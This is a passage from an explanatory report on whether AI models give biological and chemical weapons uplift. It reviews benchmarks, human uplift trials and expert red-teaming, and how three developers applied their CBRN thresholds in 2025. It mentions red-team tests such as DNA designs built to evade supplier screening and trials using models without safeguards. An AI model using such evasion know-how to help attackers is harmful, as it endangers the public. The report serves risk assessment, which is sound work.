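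Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed conversations between beginners and models from a 2025 laboratory study and found that the models of mid-2025 often gave incorrect advice. AISI was reporting at about the same time that every frontier model beat experts at troubleshooting, so models could evidently do well on prepared questions and still mislead people in practice. Rodriguez and colleagues also concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding the beginners back. They found that models in 2026 gave more accurate advice, so to the extent that bad advice was the obstacle, it should be a smaller one with newer models.

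Research also requires judgement about what to try next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests this with 20 tasks built from the private records of real laboratories. The agent sees what the scientists knew at a certain point and has to choose the next step. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they often had the relevant knowledge. The criteria reflect what each laboratory decided, so an agent may lose marks for a different but sensible choice. Even so, the agents' judgement appears to lag well behind their factual knowledge.

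Other recent tests are also closer to real research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's model predicts the results of experiments that academics have run but not yet published. In another, the company Sequitur Research measured how much of a laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone, using harmless organisms. This test is closer to hands-on work than a question set, but it takes place in simulation, which leaves out accidental spills and contamination.

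The published tests provide much less evidence about materials and scale. Plasmid design is a digital step that comes before ordering DNA, and an attacker would still have to get past suppliers that screen their orders. None of AISI's published results measures whether a model could help someone obtain restricted materials, or go from a small experiment to a quantity that could hurt many people. Capability tests also do not measure intent, which depends on who uses the model. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of the gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

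By the end of 2025, these scores meant that a developer could no longer argue that a leading model was safe because it knew too little biology or could not troubleshoot an experiment. The developer would instead have had to show that the remaining barriers were high and that its model did little to lower them. Tests of a model on its own cannot establish this, and trials with people can establish only part of it.

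The uncertainty also depends on who the model is helping. Bengio and colleagues describe an open debate about whether AI mainly makes trained people more efficient or lets beginners do things they otherwise couldn't. SecureBio's 2026 assessment of OpenAI's models focused on trained people and concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. A lack of hands-on skill is hardly a barrier for experts, so a model's reasoning ability may matter more than how well it explains a basic technique.

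### Chemical, radiological and nuclear risks

Much less evidence is available on chemistry. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2026 edition that chemical risk evaluations had received less attention than biological ones. In the Trends Report, AISI gives chemists' scores on its general and troubleshooting questions but no figure in the text for how far models have exceeded them. The protocol chart covers biology procedures, and the design test concerns DNA.

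In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark it developed with input from a US government centre for AI standards. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes it as one of the first to test whether models help with chemistry that could serve either legitimate research or harm. The benchmark also tests whether a model recognises harmful intent, so a poor result might reflect weak safeguards as much as strong chemistry knowledge.

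The two assessments contain almost nothing on radiological and nuclear weapons. AISI's Trends Report has no results on either, and the corresponding chapter of the 2026 International Report covers only biological and chemical risks. The terms appear mainly where the International Report describes companies' policies, because Anthropic, for example, defines a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither assessment has radiological or nuclear measurements to compare with the company's own.

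## Whether AI helps a novice do more

Several groups have tested whether people can do more with a model, by giving one to some participants and only the internet to others.

### What uplift means

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. A figure for uplift means little unless readers know who gets the help, what they are trying to do, what they would have used instead, and how the figure expresses the difference. A chatbot might greatly improve a beginner's chances of growing cells but not improve a virologist's at all. It might also seem very useful compared with a textbook but much less useful compared with YouTube.

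Like scores relative to experts, ratios can make a small difference look large. If the success rate rises from 5% to 10%, it doubles, but only five more people in a hundred succeed.

Developers mostly define their biological thresholds in terms of uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what people could do without it. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic sets the threshold for ASL-3 protections at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A test score could not define such a threshold, because a model can do well on a quiz by repeating procedures that anyone could find with a search engine. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) therefore argues for trials with real people that compare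 the model with the most accessible alternative, the internet.

Anthropic measures success against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. If the baseline were instead today's tools, including last year's models, each new model might show only a small uplift even as the total uplift since 2023 kept growing.

### Writing a protocol

AISI asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for viral recovery, a procedure for producing virus in a laboratory. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with those who used only the internet. The confidence interval is 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

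However, 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 20% success rate means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 1.175, and dividing that by 2.175 (itself plus one) converts it back to a success rate of 54%. The same odds ratio gives different results from different starting points:

| Success with the internet only | Success with a model, at 4.7 times the odds | Range, at 2.8 to 7.9 times the odds | Increase in the success rate |
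|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 13% to 29% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 54% | 41% to 66% | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 82% | 74% to 89% | 1.6 times |

AISI published neither the success rates nor the number of participants, so outsiders cannot tell which row is closest to the actual results. If almost nobody in the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, most people with a model may have failed too.

The participants also only had to produce a document. Models had been writing feasible protocols by themselves since late 2024, so a participant could have done well by copying a model's answer without understanding it. That is still uplift, though only in writing, because the person ends up with a usable protocol they would not otherwise have had.

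### Planning and problem-solving at a computer

Few developers have published trials with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven AI companies and lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic divided each Claude group's score by the control group's to get uplifts of 1.70× and 2.53×.

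Everyone in the trial made at least one critical error, so no plan would have worked as written, though Anthropic reported that people with Claude made substantially fewer such errors. The groups were also very small. Scores measured how complete a plan was, so an uplift of 2.53 does not mean that 2.53 times as many people could have built a weapon.

Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, while an uplift of five times, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would add significant risk. Because the control group scored 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of four times, below the five-times mark. The ratio depends heavily on how well a handful of people do without the model. Claude Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the ASL-3 threshold.

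A newer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), used a wider set of tasks. Novices worked on problems from eight collections of biology questions and computer exercises, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The paper describes people with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is another odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.5.

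On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI models scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without them and 22% for experts who had the internet but no AI. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. But models working alone often scored higher than the people using them, which suggests that many participants rejected good answers or did not know how to get them.

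On one long virology exercise, people scored no better with models (53%) than without them (58%). Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper that the exercise was based on, and they think this removed the need to search for the right source, where a model might have helped most. If so, the result shows how much uplift depends on the resources people have without a model. The study was also small. Only ten people did all of the written and multiple-choice tests, sometimes with a model and sometimes without, while another 47 did the coding exercises.

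### Early work in the laboratory

Evidence from real laboratories was scarce until 2026. In 2024, Anthropic ran a trial in which eight people followed fairly basic protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no evidence that Claude helped, because both groups did surprisingly well. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes another pilot, in which people who had never worked in a biology laboratory used the internet, some with OpenAI's o1 as well. The trial was too small to give a statistically significant result.

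AISI has done laboratory studies of its own and has published two sentences about the results. Novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to a model, and those who interacted with it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. (A wet lab is one where people handle real chemicals and biological material.)

The first finding does not establish uplift, since AISI does not say how many novices would have succeeded without a model. The second is a correlation between heavy use and success. Heavy users may have succeeded because they asked for more help, or because they were more determined or spent longer in the lab, which would have made them more likely to succeed anyway. Success could even have caused the heavy use, since people who got past the first step would have had more questions to ask than people who gave up. To separate these explanations, researchers would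 have to randomly assign how much each person could use the model.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on what it calls the largest public trial of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Because assignment was random, the two groups were probably about equally able and motivated.

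The participants worked on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that does not cause disease. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks. They had to find their own protocols and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had received four hours of training in using language models. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

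Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The success rates below are from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
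|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting, a warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a P value of 0.059. If the models had made no difference, chance would have favoured the AI group by at least this much about 6% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded at cell culture with AI and 63% without it, which is a significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one significant result is weaker evidence than if they had tested only one task. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days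 sooner.

Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. More people in the AI group than in the comparison group reached each step, except the last step of molecular cloning. They then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or substantially increased it. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it should count for less than the main result.

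Chat records and surveys give some clues to why the models did not help more. The AI group sent 23 prompts a day on average, but 40% of its members never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them work out what had gone wrong. In the cloning task, models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Members of both groups most often named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some physical techniques better by watching a demonstration than by reading about them.

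Heavier use of the models did not significantly predict success at cell culture, in contrast to what AISI found. The odds ratio of 1.39 is in the same direction as AISI's result, but its interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73. Participants' scores on a test of nonverbal reasoning did predict success, so ability is one plausible reason some people succeed with or without a model.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

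The trial was too small to compare the groups reliably at the success rates it produced. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were around 6%, so two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead.

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect that exists. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% power to detect a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%. If models had doubled the odds, a trial like this would have missed the effect nearly two times out of three. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need more than 400 people in each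 group to detect a doubling with 90% power.

The odds ratio AISI found for protocols, applied to the same 6.6%, would give a success rate of about 25%, or 19 people in the AI group instead of four. The trial would probably have detected a difference that big. Its result therefore makes a very large difference unlikely for ordinary beginners using the models of mid-2025, though it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

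Hong and colleagues conclude that models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit. They caution against treating the figure as a worst-case estimate, since people may get better at using models and companies may build specialised tools on top of them. The trial left out some difficulties an attacker would face, including setting up a laboratory, obtaining materials and combining the separate tasks into one project.

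### Whether the results conflict

The studies appear to disagree. People with access to AI models write much better protocols and plans and answer far more questions correctly than people without it, but in the largest laboratory trial they finished the work no more often.

The kind of task explains more than differences between models do. A model can do most of the work of writing a protocol, but in a laboratory the user has to carry out each step, notice when something looks wrong and describe it well enough to get useful advice. A mistake at any stage can spoil the result. Feasible protocols therefore may not lead to many successful experiments, particularly if a beginner could have found a good enough protocol online. Differences between models are unlikely to be the main reason, because the participants in the laboratory trial and in Zhang and colleagues' study used largely the same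 ones, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.

Participants also had different amounts of time, and it is hard to say how this affected the results. Anthropic's participants had two days, while those in the laboratory had up to 156 hours over eight weeks. The extra hours gave the internet group a chance to catch up by trial and error. But eight weeks was still short for a beginner, and the AI group was further along at almost every step when time ran out. With another two months, the AI group might have completed more tasks than the internet group, or its lead might have disappeared.

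AISI's laboratory finding is also consistent with the trial. AISI says novices can succeed at hard tasks with a model, and four people in the trial did, but five others succeeded without one.

Nearly all of the evidence suggests that models help novices, and this is the best argument that they already matter. In two separate studies, models multiplied the odds of success on paper or at a computer by more than four, and Anthropic's participants wrote much more complete plans with a model's help. In the laboratory, people with models got further at almost every step despite limited training and patchy use of the tools. The laboratory trial measured the average novice, but a real attacker might be unusually persistent or good at using AI. Models have also improved since the summer of 2025.

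Sceptics can reply that the main measure, chosen in advance, showed no benefit. Participants with AI had capable models without the usual safeguards, a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks, yet they were no more likely to complete the core tasks than the internet group. An attacker would first have to arrange the laboratory and materials. The evidence of a benefit comes mostly from partial progress and from an analysis the researchers chose afterwards. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so beginners can evidently learn some of these skills without AI.

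The sceptics have the stronger case on the models of mid-2025, at least against the claim that these models let typical beginners complete work they otherwise could not. But the trial does not rule out a moderate effect, which could still matter if many people tried. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. These are judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that even a large uplift in laboratory skill would raise the risk by a smaller factor.

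This evidence doesn't settle how much models help trained people. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that trials with teams of experts would be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. He also thought the result implied less risk from current models than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, but warned that trials might underestimate what models can do in the real world.

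Developers could once point to poor benchmark scores to help rule out a risk, but Righetti argues that they now need trials with people, which are slow. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Righetti therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use in between. He would accept a few months at higher risk only where a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the weights.

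## What developers concluded about biological and chemical weapons

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had to decide whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The large laboratory trial had not yet produced results, so they relied on question sets, expert opinion and, in Anthropic's case, a small planning trial. Although none concluded that its model had crossed the company's threshold, all three released their models with extra protections.

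### The thresholds in 2025

The terms in this table come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Anthropic and Google DeepMind group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "CBRN".

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | CBRN threshold for ASL-3 | High, biological and chemical | CBRN Uplift Level 1 |
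| Whom the model helps | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Novice" actors, who have a basic relevant technical background | A "low-resourced actor" |
| To do what | Make or obtain a CBRN weapon and deploy it | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Cause a mass casualty event |
| By how much | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "A substantial increase in ability" |
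| Compared with | Tools available in 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | Not using generative AI |

None of these definitions sets a numerical threshold for how much help a model must give. OpenAI's looks the easiest to meet because a novice only has to create a known threat, whereas Anthropic's includes deploying the weapon and Google's requires mass casualties. The baselines also differ slightly, since OpenAI's predates the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and Anthropic's includes early chatbots of that kind. Google's term "low-resourced" refers to an attacker's means rather than training, so it could cover a trained biologist with little money.

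Two of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, also had a higher threshold. Anthropic added one in March 2025 for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can use laboratory equipment to carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI said it would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

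Although all three thresholds cover chemical weapons, the companies did little chemical testing of their own, so their 2025 conclusions about chemical weapons rest largely on evidence about biology. OpenAI uses biological tests as an indicator for both fields because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. Anthropic ran no chemical tests in-house and drew on analysis by AISI and its American counterpart. Google DeepMind used multiple-choice chemistry questions but left more detailed assessment to outside testers.

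### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic divides its evaluations into two kinds. A rule-out test is one that a dangerous model should pass, so a clear failure shows that the model is below the threshold. A rule-in test is hard enough that passing it would show the model had crossed the threshold, and it usually requires a trial with people. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, so a clear failure would have shown that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, but passing could not show that it was above.

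Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 alongside Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that it released at the same time under the ordinary ASL-2 protections.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Two long virology tasks, five attempts | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 64% |
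| Virology troubleshooting with images | Experts' average of 22% | Above | Above |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| DNA designs that evade suppliers' screening | A viable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
| Four sets of laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on three |

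The results for Claude Opus 4 were mixed. It passed the rule-in threshold on one virology task, but did slightly worse on the weapons questions than its predecessor, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them. Anthropic considered the grading of those questions unreliable. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the models for three days and found that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, though it still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

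Claude Sonnet 4 also beat the virology experts and scored between the two marks on both long tasks, yet Anthropic was confident that it was below the threshold. Anthropic weighed all the results together, and no single score explains why it judged the two models differently. It concluded that the larger model was close enough to the threshold to worry about.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) gives two reasons for the company's decision to activate these protections. Anthropic's policy requires stronger protections both for a model that has reached a threshold and for one that the company has not shown to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic also wanted to practise using the protections before it needed them. It had begun preparing them after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not require them, so the decision was only partly a response to the test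 results.

Claude Opus 4 came with classifiers that block a narrow class of weapons-related answers, and with more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of its weights. Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

Anthropic ruled out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its higher threshold, ASL-4. The model clearly fell short on four of six computational biology tasks, and outside experts thought it unlikely to help specialists much with new kinds of weapon. Anthropic still claimed that the model could not help state programmes much, though it no longer claimed this for beginners.

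### OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in its framework that, even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology. By June its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of the o3 model to reach the High level, as Fortune's *OpenAI future models higher risk aiding bioweapons creation* (2025) reported.

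The first model that OpenAI treated as High was ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and operate software for its user. It came out in July. The results in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* system card were mixed:

- On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, it did no better than earlier models. All of them, including GPT-4o from 2024, beat the human average of 40%.
- On 108 questions about errors in published protocols, it scored below the median expert's 42%.
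- On questions about tacit knowledge, it scored above 63%, which is what an expert at the 80th percentile achieved, but below the experts' consensus score of 80%.
- SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged one and a half.

Seven outside experts also used a version without safeguards for three to five hours each. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields by reducing days of research to minutes. They expected a less experienced person to need practical skills and judgement as well, because the model still gave wrong details that could lead even a semi-experienced attacker to waste months of work.

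OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It chose the High safeguards because its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of the threshold. It argued that several recent improvements could together push a model past the threshold, even if each looked minor. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards included refusals, automatic monitoring and expert review of suspicious requests.

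OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way in August, for a different reason. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes the model as still on the cusp and gives the main purpose of the High treatment as "organizational readiness" for later updates, which might be more capable. SecureBio's results show how little the reasoning version of GPT-5 differed from o3:

| SecureBio test | GPT-5 | o3 | Human experts |
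|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 41% | 42% | 23% |
| Work with human pathogens | 54% | 58% | 31% |
| Molecular biology | 48% | 49% | 32% |
| Very rare expertise | 48% | 44% | Not given |

OpenAI released o3 in April without treating it as High capability. GPT-5 was no more dangerous than o3 on these tests, so OpenAI's treatment of its models changed much more between April and August than their measured knowledge of biology did.

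### Google DeepMind and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each of its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), so that it has warning before a model reaches one. Its previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had not crossed the CCL for CBRN. According to the AI Agent Index, this was because no Gemini model consistently or completely got a user through the key bottlenecks.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, on 1 August 2025. It scored higher than earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice biology and chemistry test that Google DeepMind reported, and its written answers were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate. But it still did not consistently help a user through all the bottlenecks. Google had cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro because that model had the same limitation.

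The assessment changed mainly because of red-teaming, in which experts play the part of an attacker. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through scenarios covering each stage of an attack by someone with few resources. They estimated how much the model would raise the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the baseline odds of success varied, but they thought the model gave substantial uplift in some stages compared with web searches. Google DeepMind did not publish the estimates, so outsiders cannot tell how large that uplift was.

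Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold, but that determining whether it had reached the CCL itself would require more evaluation. In the meantime, the company added measures to block dangerous answers, monitor use and disable abusive accounts. Before the launch, an internal council reviewed the argument that these measures were sufficient.

### What the cannot-rule-out conclusion means

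Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached their decisions by similar reasoning, which has four premises:

1. A model above the threshold would be too dangerous to release without stronger protections.
2. The model did well enough on the tests that its developer cannot confidently place it below the threshold.
3. The tests are too limited to show that it is above.
4. Leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be a much worse mistake than protecting a harmless one.

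If all four hold, the developer should apply the protections. The fourth premise does most of the work, and some arithmetic shows why. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, *H* the expected harm from releasing a model that has it without protections, *r* the share of that harm the protections would prevent, and *C* their cost, including any legitimate research they obstruct. Protecting the model is worthwhile when

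*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

Suppose, with invented figures, that the protections cost $20 million and would prevent $2 billion of expected harm if the model were dangerous. They are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%. A developer that wanted to be 95% sure before announcing that a model had crossed the threshold would reach a "cannot rule out" conclusion at any probability between 1% and 95%, so readers cannot tell from that conclusion alone where in the range the model lies.

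It is also easy to confuse with the other possible verdicts:

| Verdict | What the developer believes | Example from 2025 | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not crossed | The model lacks the capability | Claude Sonnet 4 | Ordinary ones |
| Early warning | The model is near enough that it, or an update, might soon have the capability | Gemini 2.5 Pro in cyber security | More frequent testing, and sometimes extra protections |
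| Cannot rule out | The model may already have the capability | Claude Opus 4 | Those for the threshold |
| Crossed | The model has the capability | None of these biological decisions | Those for the threshold |

Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early warning alert threshold in biology, and could not rule out that it had also reached the critical capability level (CCL). A model can reach the alert threshold and still be clearly below the CCL, as Google thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was in cyber security. By November 2025, Google had made "cannot rule out being at the CCL" a formal status in its assessments.

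Concluding that a model's danger cannot be ruled out shifts the burden of proof. When a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, it releases the model with ordinary protections unless someone shows that it is dangerous. Under the cannot-rule-out standard, the developer has to apply stronger protections unless it can show that the model is not dangerous. Anthropic had written this rule into its policy, while OpenAI presented it as a precaution it had chosen to take.

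Showing that a model is not dangerous becomes harder as models improve. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. They argued that poor results are good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that good results are highly ambiguous. They calculated that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and found that models had reached top scores on most of the public sets. Once every new model passes a set, it can no longer be used to rule out dangerous capabilities.

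The developer now also has to show that its safeguards work. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, pointed out that OpenAI was for the first time basing its safety claim on safeguards, not only on what its model could not do.

### Whether the conclusion is evasive or alarmist

Some critics think the cannot-rule-out conclusion lets a company get credit for caution without stating what its model can do, admitting anything that might interest a regulator or a court, or setting a date for finding out. AI Lab Watch made a related complaint about o3, which had outscored 94% of the virologists who took a troubleshooting test. OpenAI never explained why it thought o3 did not provide meaningful uplift, and the blog found it unclear what test result would have concerned the company.

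The wording confuses people. In the system card, OpenAI commits only to treating ChatGPT Agent as High, but *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described OpenAI as "classifying" it that way. So did Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, in a post quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had.

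A defender can answer that the company applies the same safeguards either way. A firm answer might take a laboratory trial of a year or more, and the company would have replaced the model by then. Demanding a firm answer at release could also backfire. Ho and Berg note that companies have an incentive to underreport biological capabilities or test them too little, because a finding of danger brings extra restrictions. If companies had to choose between "crossed" and "not crossed", some would choose "not crossed" to avoid those restrictions.

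This defence is convincing for the weeks around a release, but less so when a company repeats the conclusion from one model to the next without specifying what evidence would settle the matter. Anthropic's published marks are better than none, but Ho and Berg could not tell where the marks for its planning trial came from.

The opposite objection is that the conclusion makes weak evidence sound alarming. Nobody had shown that a novice could build a weapon with any of these models. Every participant in Anthropic's planning trial made a critical error, and the experts who tried ChatGPT Agent thought its mistakes could delay an attacker by months. The laboratory trial later found no significant benefit from models of that generation. Yet newspapers reported that a chatbot could aid the development of biological weapons, and Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers might sometimes block legitimate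 questions. Several false alarms might also make people less likely to believe a real one.

When the companies concluded that they could not rule out a danger, they were not asserting that the model was dangerous, and they were fairly clear about this in their own documents. The laboratory trial was too small to exclude a moderate benefit, and its results came out months after the companies had to decide. Ho and Berg were not persuaded that the tests gave strong evidence of danger from amateurs, but they thought Anthropic was largely justified because the available evidence made the risk plausible.

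The sceptics were right that the evidence was thin, but that alone does not make the decisions wrong. Their objection would be stronger if the protections were very burdensome. Anthropic designed its measures to block only a narrow class of weapons-related help, so a false alarm had little effect on most users. The charge of evasion is more serious in the long run, because a company can avoid it only by continuing to investigate after release.

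### Whether the companies moved early or late

AISI published its trends only in December 2025, but they show what leading models could already do when the companies made their decisions.

| Date | AISI's findings | Companies' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | A model first beats experts on biology questions | |
| Mid-2024 | A model first beats experts at troubleshooting in text | |
| Late 2024 | Models first write feasible protocols | |
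| February 2025 | | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2 |
| April 2025 | | OpenAI releases o3 without treating it as High |
| May 2025 | | Anthropic puts Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 |
| Mid-2025 | A model first beats experts at troubleshooting from images | |
| July and August 2025 | | OpenAI and Google DeepMind add protections to ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |

Models had therefore outperformed experts on general biology questions for more than a year before any of the three companies acted. The companies' own tests show a similar delay. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded the expert average on the virology test with images, and GPT-4o had beaten the human average on OpenAI's version.

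The delay alone does not mean that the companies were late, since their thresholds concern what a beginner could do with a model, not its test scores. They added their protections at about the time models surpassed experts at troubleshooting from images, the AISI test closest to laboratory work. Nobody had demonstrated a significant benefit from models in actual laboratories, so the companies were early by that measure.

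However, OpenAI was late by its own standard. In April it ruled out the High threshold for o3, but it had little basis for doing so if it could not rule it out in August for GPT-5, which did about as well on the same tests. Anthropic acted more consistently. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it warned that its next models might need ASL-3 protections, and it had them ready three months later.

### How the verdicts have changed

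Google DeepMind was the first of the three to return to the question. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) reported that further analysis had confirmed Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had not reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer and generally more capable model, had not even reached the alert threshold.

Google had changed the threshold in between. The September 2025 version of its framework covers "low to medium resourced actors" and requires that the model's help lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Including medium-resourced actors broadens the threshold, but expected harm also depends on how many people would try, how likely they are to succeed and how many they could hurt. A model can therefore improve on biology questions without coming closer to the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro did score significantly higher than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on a set of laboratory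 questions. Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm in these scenarios highly uncertain.

Google based its new verdict on test evidence as well as a changed definition. Red-teamers found that Gemini 3 Pro mainly saved time and offered little that was not already on the web. Outside testers thought it could save time for people with technical training but was of minimal and sometimes negative use to people with less. Google also considered early results from an outside laboratory trial of novices, which had used an older Gemini model. The description of that trial closely matches the trial with 153 participants.

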